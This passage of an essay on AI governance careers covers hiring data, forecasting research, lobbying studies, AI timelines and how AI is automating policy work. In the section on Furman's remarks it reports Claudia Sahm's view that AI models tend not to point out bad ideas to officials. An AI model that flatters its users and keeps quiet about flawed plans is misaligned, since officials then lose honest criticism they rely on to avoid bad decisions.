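Together, these sources suggest that technical candidates have become easier to find than people who know how governments work, at least among applicants to AI safety organisations. The opposite may be true in government. The Horizon fellowship, for example, selects people for technical knowledge and then teaches them policy skills.

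### Three years of job advertisements

Job advertisements have one advantage over surveys because an employer who pays for a post has to decide what it needs. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labels each job with one or more main skills. Research appeared in 43% of postings, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21%, information security in 19% and management in 14%. Strategy became a separate label in mid-2024 and appeared in 12% of postings after that.

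Employers differ widely in ways the averages don't show. The table lists Britain's AI Security Institute separately from other public bodies because the institute posted more than half of the public-sector jobs.

| Employer | Postings | Policy | Research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% | 54% | 33% |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 75% | 40% | 12% |
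| AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% | 39% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 30% | 47% | not given |

The skills in demand depend on the employer. Three-quarters of the public-sector jobs outside the British institute called for policy skills, and about one in eight called for software engineering. AI companies most often wanted information security, which appeared in 49% of their postings.

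People who combine skills also seem to be in demand. Nearly half of policy jobs (414 of 890) were also labelled research, which fits Clarke's finding that employers wanted policy researchers. The analysis lists eight common pairings, but none combines policy with software engineering or information security, the combination that people who want "bridge" careers have in mind. That may partly be because the labels record only a job's main skills, so an adviser's job that requires a working knowledge of chips might be labelled only as policy.

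Of 349 leadership posts, with titles such as "director" or "head", 52% called for management, 34% for policy and 27% for strategy, but only 9% for research and 3% for software engineering. The author had expected more of them to need a technical or research background. Technical experts may therefore need to learn management before they can lead an organisation, although many leaders could need technical knowledge that the labels don't record.

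80,000 Hours selects jobs for its job board that it believes could do a lot of good, so the mix partly reflects its opinions about which work matters. Organisations also fill some posts privately, and the author suspected that this was especially common for senior ones. Political jobs that people get through a former colleague or a campaign may never appear on the board.

Counting job postings measures demand for a skill but not its supply. Research appears in more postings than any other skill, but researchers aren't scarce if hundreds of good ones apply for each job.

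### The claim that generalists are the biggest gap

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering AI safety, argued that the field had become much better at training researchers but had neglected almost everyone else (Topaz, agucova and Bates, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*).

They use "generalists" to mean people who can plan, manage and carry out many kinds of project other than research. Their examples include programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders. These are mostly all-round organisers rather than the strategic generalists in Flynn's argument. They would class someone whose job is to work out whether a treaty would help as a researcher, and so as part of the group they consider easier to hire.

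The residency they launched alongside the article shows the kind of work they have in mind. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, members of its first class were running workshops for professionals, building a directory of job candidates, supporting university groups and serving as chiefs of staff. A June 2026 post by someone trying to enter the field, *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, uses "generalist" differently again, to mean a specialist in anything other than research or policy.

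Topaz and colleagues based their argument on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior people. They counted more than 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other jobs, with around 300 places. The training places are split in roughly the same proportion as the existing workforce, which they estimated at a few thousand people in AI safety research and a few hundred in the other jobs. To show a shortage, they would need to show that the workforce itself has the wrong proportions.

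Their figures on applications are more persuasive because they compare the jobs with the people available to fill them. They said research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. These numbers come from their own experience and from anecdotes.

They also believed that the field lacked the coordination and political will to carry out all its good policy and technical ideas. This resembles Green-Lowe's argument for advocacy, but it leads to different hires, because a well-organised programme manager doesn't necessarily know how to get an amendment through a committee.

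Kairos had an interest in the conclusion, since it was launching a programme to train generalists. Later in the year, Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work on university groups, research training and workshops as well as generalists. This interest doesn't make the claim false. An earlier advertisement from Kairos offered $5,000 to anyone who referred its first generalist hire, so it was willing to pay to solve the problem in its own hiring.

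The gap may already be narrowing. Kairos reported that MATS had opened a track for founders and people who build up the field, and that many more people were moving from research into generalist work. A widely known shortage can attract enough newcomers to ease within a year, particularly if the work is quick to learn.

### Shortages and rejected applicants

In 2019, Rethink Charity found that 23% of the members who answered a question about barriers to greater involvement said it was too hard to get a job in effective altruism, although the movement's leaders had been reporting shortages for at least two years. Similarly, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that many technical research fellowships in AI safety today accept fewer than 3% of applicants, while organisations complain that they can't find the people they need.

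These facts are compatible if employers lack people who can work unsupervised. MATS found that there were too few experienced researchers to supervise all the promising juniors, so organisations hired only people who needed little help. More inexperienced applicants don't relieve that shortage, and hiring them would take up more of the experienced researchers' time. One respondent in 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey said that the problem was "coming to trust and train people" more than a lack of people who could eventually do the work.

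Several of the 2017 respondents doubted that higher pay would end the shortage. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by only about 10%. Others said that a higher offer to a new recruit would be unfair to existing staff unless everyone got a rise. An economist might reply that these organisations were short of people at the salaries they were prepared to pay, which is a milder problem than a lack of suitable people.

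Having one more applicant can also be worth much less than filling a job. In a 2024 Rethink Priorities survey, leaders valued filling a junior post at about $272,000 on average, but hiring their first choice over their second at only about $89,000. For senior posts, the figures were $1.45 million and $455,000.

So a new applicant who beats everyone else for a junior job adds roughly the smaller amount if the organisation would have filled the job anyway, and the larger amount if nobody else was good enough. An applicant who isn't hired adds nothing to that organisation, even if their skill is said to be scarce. The exact sums deserve little weight, because respondents found the questions difficult and their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 or more. In 2017, many people answered one of the harder questions the wrong way round.

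Employers can create some of the scarcity they report by requiring knowledge they could teach. Suppose 60 applicants for a job managing a fellowship could do it well, but only three of them already know the AI safety field. An employer who requires that knowledge has three candidates. The requirement may be justified, since a manager who doesn't understand the field might choose the wrong fellows, but an employer willing to spend two months teaching it could choose from all 60.

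Some readers of these reports blame the employers. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing* argued that organisations in the field can't define what they need, so they write the wrong job requirements and screen out the wrong people. Another, on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thought that many recruiters lacked expertise and feared making a bad hire, so they favoured people they already knew. Neither commenter gave figures. But MATS reported that the strongest signal in technical hiring was having worked with a candidate or hearing praise from a trusted colleague. That would make it hard for outsiders to prove themselves even if recruiters were competent.

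In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning to its earlier surveys that the term "talent gap" had caused confusion, and that it was much more useful to discuss which specific skills were holding back work on a particular problem. For AI governance, that would mean knowing how many suitable people apply for each kind of post and how long the post stays empty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found "close to zero" public information about hiring needs at governance organisations. Its evidence on training programmes is mixed, as most governance fellowships received plenty of applications but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for.

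## Whether breadth, expertise or contacts bring influence in other policy fields

Employers' hiring preferences don't show whether the people they favor judge policies better or persuade more officials. Researchers in other fields have tested parts of this question by scoring experts' forecasts and comparing what clients pay different kinds of lobbyists.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

A strategist who recommends a treaty or a licensing rule is partly forecasting its effects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years testing the accuracy of experts' political forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As Dan Gardner and Tetlock explain in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Tetlock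 compared their answers with random guessing and with simple rules such as predicting more of the same.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rules. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, but style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and were comfortable with uncertainty "foxes". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives their scores on one of the book's measures of accuracy, where higher is better.

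| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each trend | 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.070 |

Forecasters who drew on many ideas ("foxes") did better than those who relied on one big idea ("hedgehogs"), but a fairly simple model did better than both. The best human forecasters could predict only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average.

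One reason for the gap is that hedgehogs seldom changed their minds. Tetlock used the odds that experts had given beforehand to calculate how far a surprising result should have shifted their beliefs. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If a result should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 50% and a typical hedgehog to about 70%.

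### Specialists can be foxes

"Fox" describes how someone reasons, not how many subjects they cover, so this finding does not by itself favor strategic generalists. A hardware engineer can be a fox if they check several explanations before predicting what Nvidia will do. A strategist who explains every question about AI through great-power rivalry is a hedgehog, even if the theory covers many countries and centuries.

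Tetlock also asked experts to make predictions outside their own fields, where they were well-informed amateurs. Foxes predicted better in their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs did worse in their own fields, perhaps because they knew enough there to defend a favourite theory. Specialist knowledge therefore helped people who were willing to doubt their theories.

Gardner and Tetlock thought that political forecasters gain little from knowing more than an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing. But the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), pointed out that in the book's one major comparison with laypeople, psychology students at Berkeley were far less accurate than the experts, and even less accurate than random guessing.

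*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports a similar mixture in a later forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. The most accurate forecasters tended to be open-minded, good at reasoning and knowledgeable about politics. Training in probability, working in teams, spending longer on each question and updating forecasts often also helped. This is more encouraging than Flynn's account of strategic talent, since people can practise these habits and see how they score. But tournament forecasters are given their questions, and Flynn wanted people who could work out what to ask.

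### Objections to Tetlock's test

Caplan thought the study made experts look worse than they are. Tetlock left out questions he considered too easy, on which experts would have done far better than chance. He also grouped the possible answers into sensible categories, which kept random guesses from being absurd. Experts would have had a large lead over chance if the questions had included whether the US would hold its next presidential election on schedule. This is a good objection to the claim that experts hardly beat chance, but it does less to explain why foxes beat hedgehogs, since both groups faced the hard questions.

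The economist John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs, arguing that they understand causes and so might be better at predicting what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, which Tetlock's exercises hadn't tested. Strategists mostly make forecasts of this kind. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock doubted that hedgehogs would do better, but agreed that the idea deserved a test. Such a test would be difficult because governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as the forecaster imagined it, so a forecaster who turns out wrong can blame the difference.

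They also conceded that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the bold predictions that come true, but raise many false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs $1 and reliably prevents a loss of $1,000, then even 99 false alarms for every real one are acceptable. But precautions against AI risk may themselves do harm, as Flynn feared, which would make false alarms much worse.

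Considering scenarios can make forecasts less accurate, which matters for people who use them to plan for AI. Tetlock asked experts to consider several possible futures before making a forecast, hoping this would open their minds. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores didn't change. Foxes became less accurate because they gave too much weight to unlikely stories. A detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. For example, people may think a dam collapse that drowns many Californians is more likely than a mass drowning in California from any cause. Scenarios may still be useful for checking whether a policy would help in several futures, since that doesn't require estimating how likely each one is.

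A group may also be a better source of breadth than one broad thinker. Gardner and Tetlock noted that the average of a group's forecasts is often more accurate than those of at least 80% of its members. A funder could therefore average the estimates of ten specialists with different backgrounds.

### Forecasting AI

Tetlock's results probably apply to short-range questions about AI, such as whether Congress will pass a bill this year. For technical progress, his finding that simple extrapolation performed well is more relevant than his finding that foxes outpredicted hedgehogs. METR's task-length measurements give forecasters a trend to extend, so the specialists who produce such data may improve forecasts more than a strategist could. However, when a subject changes quickly, forecasters have less time to learn from their mistakes before the old patterns stop holding.

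The worst outcomes are even harder to forecast, because there are no past cases to extrapolate from and no record of successful forecasts to check. Tetlock (2025) lists a forecasting tournament on existential risk and a study of how people update their beliefs in debates about AI risk, so his methods have been applied to the subject. But a tournament can't score a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to be useful. People who predict elections well may also judge that risk well, but this is an assumption.

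Accuracy doesn't guarantee influence either. Better-known experts tended to make less accurate forecasts, although the link was weak. Tetlock thought the media liked pundits who stuck to their position in an argument, as hedgehogs do. A strategist with good judgement may therefore need help to be heard.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

US lobbying firms must report what each client paid, the issues they lobbied on and the names of the lobbyists. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) used these reports to study about 37,000 federal lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. It counted lobbyists as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, concerned the same issue, and as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign.

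The donations were small, with a median of $500, and the researchers treated them as a sign of an existing relationship. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39% had donated to the relative, so donations are an incomplete measure of close ties.

Connections affected which issues lobbyists worked on. For example, when a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to take up defence too. The overlap between a legislator's new issues and a lobbyist's new issues was 17% to 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on the method.

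Clients paid more for connections than for specialist knowledge. A lobbying report was worth 3% to 5% more if the team included a specialist in one of its issues, and 8% to 10% more if someone on the team was connected to a politician who dealt with one of them. The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300. A separate estimate of what individual lobbyists added to a fee covered about 3,900 people with at least six years of activity. Connections still raised fees, especially for lobbyists with many of them, and so did White House experience, but specialists earned no premium.

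Politicians still seemed to want knowledge. Most of the lobbyists connected to a given politician belonged to the same party, but 17% of the non-specialists and about 26% of the specialists came from the other party. If politicians were only exchanging favours, they would have little reason to cross party lines more often for specialists. The researchers also looked for signs that expertise paid only when combined with connections, and found none.

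### When the senator leaves

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator generated 24% less revenue after the senator left office. They had lost a contact in power but still knew just as much about procedure and policy. Studying these departures helps separate the effect of contacts from that of ability, since well-connected lobbyists might earn more because they are more capable, and capable people make more contacts.

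In an earlier version of the paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured each lobbyist's revenue every six months from 1998 to 2008. They compared lobbyists whose former employer had left office with others whose former employer belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed. A typical former staffer lost about $182,000 a year in the value of the contracts they worked on, which is not the same as losing that much salary. Revenue hadn't been falling before the senator left. It dropped in the first six months afterward and was still about 20% lower three years later.

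The size of the loss depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists lost 36% if their senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for the Appropriations Committee, but nothing measurable if the senator sat on neither. The average loss for former House staff was too small to distinguish from zero, although those whose member sat on the tax-writing committee lost 35%. The Senate results come from only 88 lobbyists who lost a contact, so the figures for single committees are less certain than the overall one.

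This is the best evidence so far that contacts have value apart from knowledge, and it shows how quickly that value can disappear. Someone who goes into Congress to influence AI policy would be unwise to depend on one senator, even a powerful one.

### Fees and influence

Fees show what clients are willing to pay for, which may include meetings that change nothing. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no direct evidence that the fees bought clients better laws, though they thought the willingness to pay suggested that clients expected this.

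A lobbyist's price also depends on scarcity. Companies can get technical knowledge from their own engineers or from universities, so a lobbyist can't charge much for it, even when it determines the content of a law. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that connections were scarcer than expertise, but expertise may have mattered at least as much to the final text. They also found that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy. The study's "specialists" concentrated on one issue, and some may have known little science. The study therefore provides little evidence about the value of an engineer who can find the loophole in a chip rule.

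Both sets of researchers left in-house lobbyists out of their analysis of fees, although these made up about 40% of the lobbyists in Bertrand and colleagues' data. That group would include an AI safety charity's own advocates. The records also omit lobbyists who don't register, whom Draca, who co-wrote the Senate study, has since examined.

The finding that contacts expire should hold for AI, because senators leave office whatever subject a lobbyist works on. The small premium for specialists may be larger in AI. Congress had dealt with health care and defence for decades, so its members and staff already knew a lot about them. They know less about AI, and what they learn goes out of date sooner, so specialists should be more useful to them. Lobbying fees are hardly any evidence of what helps prevent the worst outcomes, because clients pay for results they can see, such as a tax break, and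 nobody can see the unprecedented disaster that a good rule prevented.

### CSET and the chip controls

Bertrand and colleagues estimate that when spending on an issue doubled, the number of lobbyists working on it rose by about 40%, but the share who were specialists fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Specialists' revenue didn't detectably rise. It seems that people can move into a busy issue quickly, without years of preparation. People who build expertise before a subject becomes popular may therefore be less in demand later than they hope.

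But early specialists may shape a policy without being paid more for it, and supporters of early expertise in AI governance cite CSET as an example. It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA. In April 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued in a paper published with Brookings that the US and its allies should keep China dependent on imported chips by restricting exports of the equipment for making advanced ones. Less than three years earlier, Flynn had advised most people to wait.

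Matheny sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. In March 2021 the commission also recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and Matheny joined the White House the same month. The chip rule of October 2022 also restricted exports of this equipment to China.

The public record, including the papers, the commission's report and the appointments, shows that people from CSET had the opportunity to influence the rule. Supporters infer that they did influence it, because the rule resembled the research and former CSET staff worked near the officials responsible.

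The inference is reasonable, but the government was already moving toward such controls. The Trump administration restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, when CSET was a few months old. Before Khan and Flynn's paper appeared, the administration was also pressing the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Matheny left the White House about three months before the 2022 rule came out. The government would probably have imposed some kind of control without CSET, though CSET's research may have affected the details or timing.

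Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2022 without CSET. The lobbying researchers could compare dozens of people whose senator had left office with others whose senator hadn't, but there was only one set of chip controls. Asking the officials is of limited help because they may have forgotten where they first met an idea, and Tetlock found that experts tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. Researchers and their funders also have an interest in claiming credit. A draft that changed after a briefing would be better evidence, and so would an unusual proposal that had appeared in only one paper before it appeared in the rule.

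The CSET case doesn't separate expertise from contacts either. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official before founding CSET, so its work had a better chance of reaching the right people than the same work from unknown authors. CSET is good evidence that early research combined with government experience brings influence, but weak evidence that research alone does.

### Good advice that changed nothing

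In May 1930, while Congress was considering a bill to raise tariffs, 1,028 American economists signed a petition against it. They had relevant knowledge and agreed with one another, but Congress passed the bill anyway, and President Hoover signed it in June. The bill's supporters wanted to protect particular industries and farmers, and the economists' warnings didn't change that.

Gardner and Tetlock tell a similar story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a statistician for the US Army during the Second World War. Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and warned against using them. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

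More research wouldn't have helped in either case, because the people in charge had already heard the experts' conclusion. CSET was in a better position because many officials already wanted to limit China's access to advanced technology. Its researchers could tell them which equipment mattered and which allies made it. Early expertise seems most likely to influence policy when it shows officials how to do something they already want to do.

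That makes CSET a better guide to some parts of AI policy than to others. Rivalry with China was a familiar concern, and the chipmaking supply chain changed slowly enough for an analysis from 2020 to still be useful in 2022. Someone who studied how to test the language models of 2020 would have had to redo much of the work by 2022. Experts on unprecedented disasters may also have to persuade officials that the danger is real before those officials want advice on details. Specialists in the worst AI risks have no earlier case to cite, whereas biosecurity specialists could point to past pandemics when COVID-19 arrived.

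## How fast AI progress changes which skills are worth building

Career advice from the past decade assumed that people had years to learn a skill and that AI would not soon do the same work for a few cents. Neither assumption is safe in December 2026. Someone choosing what to study now must guess how much time they have to learn it and whether AI will be able to do the work by the time they finish.

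### Crunch time

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser advised people to build credibility over many years for an "AI crunch time". He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, and guessed that it would last two to 15 years. He expected many of the biggest decisions to be made by technology and national security officials in the US, China and a few other countries, by AI companies with a lot of computing power, and perhaps by a few chip companies. People usually take years to become influential in any of these governments or companies.

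If crunch time began in 2025, the earliest date in that range, it would end between 2027 and 2040. Forecasters' current estimates span almost exactly the same years.

At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but much of the data came from Anthropic.

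In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep speeding up progress, perhaps fitting ten years of it into six months. Erdil thought the evidence for this was too weak to consider it likely.

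These forecasts change much faster than anyone can finish a degree. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in three months Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that METR's report implied in November. Later evidence could push the dates back again. A student should therefore prefer training that is worth something if they stop halfway, such as a doctorate they can leave with a master's degree.

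### A doctorate, a fellowship or a job now

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher may exist before the student's first term ends. If full automation comes in 2040, the student will have eight years to use the degree. A one-year fellowship that starts at the same time will end in 2028, and a job can start within months.

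An invented example shows how much the forecasts matter to this choice. Suppose the student starts an ordinary job, a fellowship or a doctorate at the beginning of 2027. In an ordinary job, they do one unit of useful work a year. A fellow also does one unit in the first year, because fellows work in real offices, and 1.5 units in each later year. A doctoral student does no useful work for five years and then three units a year. The work stops mattering when AI overtakes human experts, at the end of either 2028 or 2040.

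| | AI overtakes in 2028 | AI overtakes in 2040 | Average at 50% chance of 2028 | Average at 20% chance of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job now | 2 | 14 | 8 | 11.6 |
| One-year fellowship | 2.5 | 20.5 | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Five-year doctorate | 0 | 27 | 13.5 | 21.6 |

The last two columns roughly match Kokotajlo's and Erdil's odds, respectively. The doctorate ranks first in both, even though it achieves nothing if AI arrives early, because a late arrival leaves so many more years of work.

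That ranking can change if work is more valuable in the early scenario, when fewer people will have had time to prepare. If the early scenario has a 50% chance, the fellowship overtakes the doctorate once early-scenario work counts for more than 2.6 times as much. If the chance is 20%, early-scenario work has to count for more than ten times as much. So Kokotajlo's odds make it much easier to justify starting work sooner, but they don't rule out a doctorate.

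The result depends equally on how much the doctorate raises the student's output. If it doubled output instead of tripling it, the fellowship would be the better choice in both columns. A doctorate would probably less than double a future congressional aide's output, but someone who wants to design tamper-proof chips may be unable to do the work at all without years of study.

The example also assumes that human work loses its value overnight. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, although future jobs would be radically different. Gradual change seems especially likely in government, where an agency may take years to approve an AI system for confidential material. Someone who graduates in 2032 could therefore still be useful even if the 2027 forecast is right.

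The forecast by Lifland and colleagues applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but they want companies to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement. If people in AI governance who share that aim succeed, AI will arrive later than forecast, and the extra years will make long training worthwhile. It therefore makes sense for some students to prepare for those years even if they expect AI to arrive early.

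### Why a senior official may choose differently

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed this problem in the organization's May 2026 interview *Benjamin Todd 谈论为什么我们需要更新职业规划建议*, which is in English. He described three scenarios for AI progress. In the first, AI that can do almost any job at a computer arrives by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop improving and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

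Some people argue that everyone should act as if the first scenario is true, because it is the most dangerous and the world is least ready for it. Todd thought this was wrong for most students, who can do little by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government post might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. The graduate can therefore do better by planning for the second scenario, despite the risk of being too late.

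Todd's numbers imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as a person's effectiveness grows fast enough to outweigh the fall in the value of a given amount of help. Someone who becomes 10 times as effective in ten years improves by about 26% a year, so waiting is worthwhile if that value falls by less than about 21% a year. For someone who becomes 100 times as effective, the improvement is about 58% a year and the threshold is about 37%. A senior official who is improving by only 5% a year should use their position now if the value of help is falling by more than about 5% a year. People who agree on every forecast can therefore be right to make different plans if they are improving at different rates.

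Todd's example supports patience, but not particularly a doctorate, since the official in it gained influence by working in government. It also describes someone who was promoted. If only about one entrant in ten reaches a senior post, as 80,000 Hours assumed in 2019, the average graduate gains much less from waiting than Todd's figures suggest.

People who already have a relevant skill may not need to wait. Todd said that many had moved into AI safety within months by taking a short course, talking to people at the organisations they wanted to join, applying widely and completing a small project to show employers. He suggested asking people at those organisations how to become the best possible candidate in three months. METR had told him that it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff to do one or two in the next quarter, so an engineer who could run one of them would gain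 little from another degree.

### Policy work that AI already does

Jason Furman, an economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 of the council's staff. The council is a small White House office that works like an internal think tank. Furman made the remark when he launched Econvitals, a site of economic data and analysis that he had built with AI. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) covered the objections that followed.

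In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) thought that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it. As a junior staff member in the 1990s, he had tracked data, done short analyses and drafted memos, reports and speeches. He thought AI could do 95% of that job under the direction of senior colleagues. The other 5% was helping his boss on trips, which once included finding a new tie after a spill.

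Furman didn't think AI could replace the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, who spends most of the time in meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists. He also expected most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, to be safer than many senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers. The two offices hire similar people, but those at the National Economic Council spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions.

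If the same is true of AI governance, think tank researchers who mainly read, summarise and draft are more exposed than legislative staff who negotiate. Think tank research is also one of the easiest paths for outsiders to enter, so AI may be taking over the work that newcomers find easiest to get.

Furman's figures are an experienced manager's judgement, and nobody has tested them by running the council with ten people. But other evidence points the same way. In *Robot economists' rise*, Irwin and Brown (2026) called AI "shockingly good" at much of what economists produce, including at think tanks and government agencies. They also thought these abilities had far outpaced people's understanding of how to use and oversee them. In November 2026 the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, published "How I'm Writing a Paper About Human Research Assistants Without Any".

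Automating part of a job doesn't always reduce the number of people doing it. Todd gave the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. AI has made that part faster, but their employment and pay have risen. Whether this happens in other jobs depends on how much more of the work people want. Todd gave accounting as an example of limited demand, because most people do their accounts only once a year.

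If AI makes policy memos ten times cheaper to produce, congressional staffers will probably receive more of them but will still have, by Green-Lowe's estimate, only minutes a year to think about AI. People whom staffers already trust to tell them which memos matter may therefore become more valuable.

Fast AI progress may also make it harder for newcomers to prove their ability and gain experience. Advisers have long told applicants to prove themselves by writing something good, but a polished paper is weaker evidence of ability if a model could have written it. Employers may respond with supervised tests or rely more on recommendations, which favour people who already have contacts. Furman credited his first job with making him the person he is today. An office that stops hiring juniors may save money for several years, but eventually it will lack people experienced enough to replace its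 senior staff.

### Telling the president that an idea is bad

One of the strongest replies to Furman came from Claudia Sahm, an economist who used to work for him. According to 凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, Sahm argued that the council's most important task is stopping bad ideas, and that AI models tend not to point them out. The economist Kenneth Arrow often said that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo for the council in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs.

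Sahm thought that staff economists are more likely to say no than their politically appointed bosses. Many are on leave from universities or on loan from other agencies, so they have less to lose. Junior staff are also useful because they haven't yet absorbed every doctrine of economics, and a puzzled look from one of them can show that a project needs rethinking.

Sahm's claim about AI may not hold for long, since an official can ask a model to attack a plan instead of improving it. This would help a lot with some tasks. When officials were rushing to finish the 2022 chip rule, a model could have spent an afternoon looking for the cheapest way to get a chip below the thresholds, and might have suggested a slower link between chips. The argument about independence is harder to answer. A model has no university post to return to, and a president who dislikes its objection can tell it to write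 a memo in favour, whereas a staff economist who refuses to change a memo forces the president to notice the disagreement.

Independence is a particular problem in AI policy because the companies that sell the best models are also the ones governments want to regulate. Suppose an agency asks a developer's model whether a proposed rule on reporting accidents is too strict for developers. Even if the answer is fair, the agency will find it hard to defend in public. Using models from several companies would help if the companies' interests differ, but all of them may want weaker rules. An agency also has to decide whether it can safely give an unpublished draft rule to an outside company's model.

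### Can AI judge a proposal?

Drafting a proposal is easier to automate than deciding whether it deserves support. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar kind of judgement in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident about which was better. They estimated that human researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

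A score of 60% is about 55 correct answers out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The model was therefore probably better than guessing, but 92 pairs are too few to show by how much.

The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the researchers were right. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which produced useful results. A model that consistently disagrees with experts might have worse judgement than they do, or different priorities. Baig and colleagues used human opinion because much safety research, such as work on the risks of future systems, has no answer that anyone can check yet.

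Some policy judgements are easier to check than research proposals. A lawyer can look up whether existing law protects AI whistleblowers, and forecasters can find out within months whether a bill passed. A developer could train or test a model on thousands of such questions. The largest policy questions are harder to check than most research proposals, because nobody can observe whether a treaty prevented a disaster.

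A policy version of TASTE would also need experts who agree. It could probably use questions about company practices, on which Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement, but not questions about broad goals, on which Muehlhauser found very little. Even with excellent judgement, a model given only the text of a bill could give bad advice because it lacks information that a human adviser may have, such as which committee chair has privately promised to block the bill.

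### Cheap facts or cheap synthesis

Some people take these changes as a reason to invest in judgement and trust. An official who doesn't know what fine-tuning costs can now ask a model, whereas a few years ago they had to find an expert. Advisers whose main qualification is a couple of AI courses therefore lose much of their advantage. People who know what the official should be asking, and whom the official will believe, are still scarce. Furman's comparison of the two White House offices supports this view, and so does TASTE.

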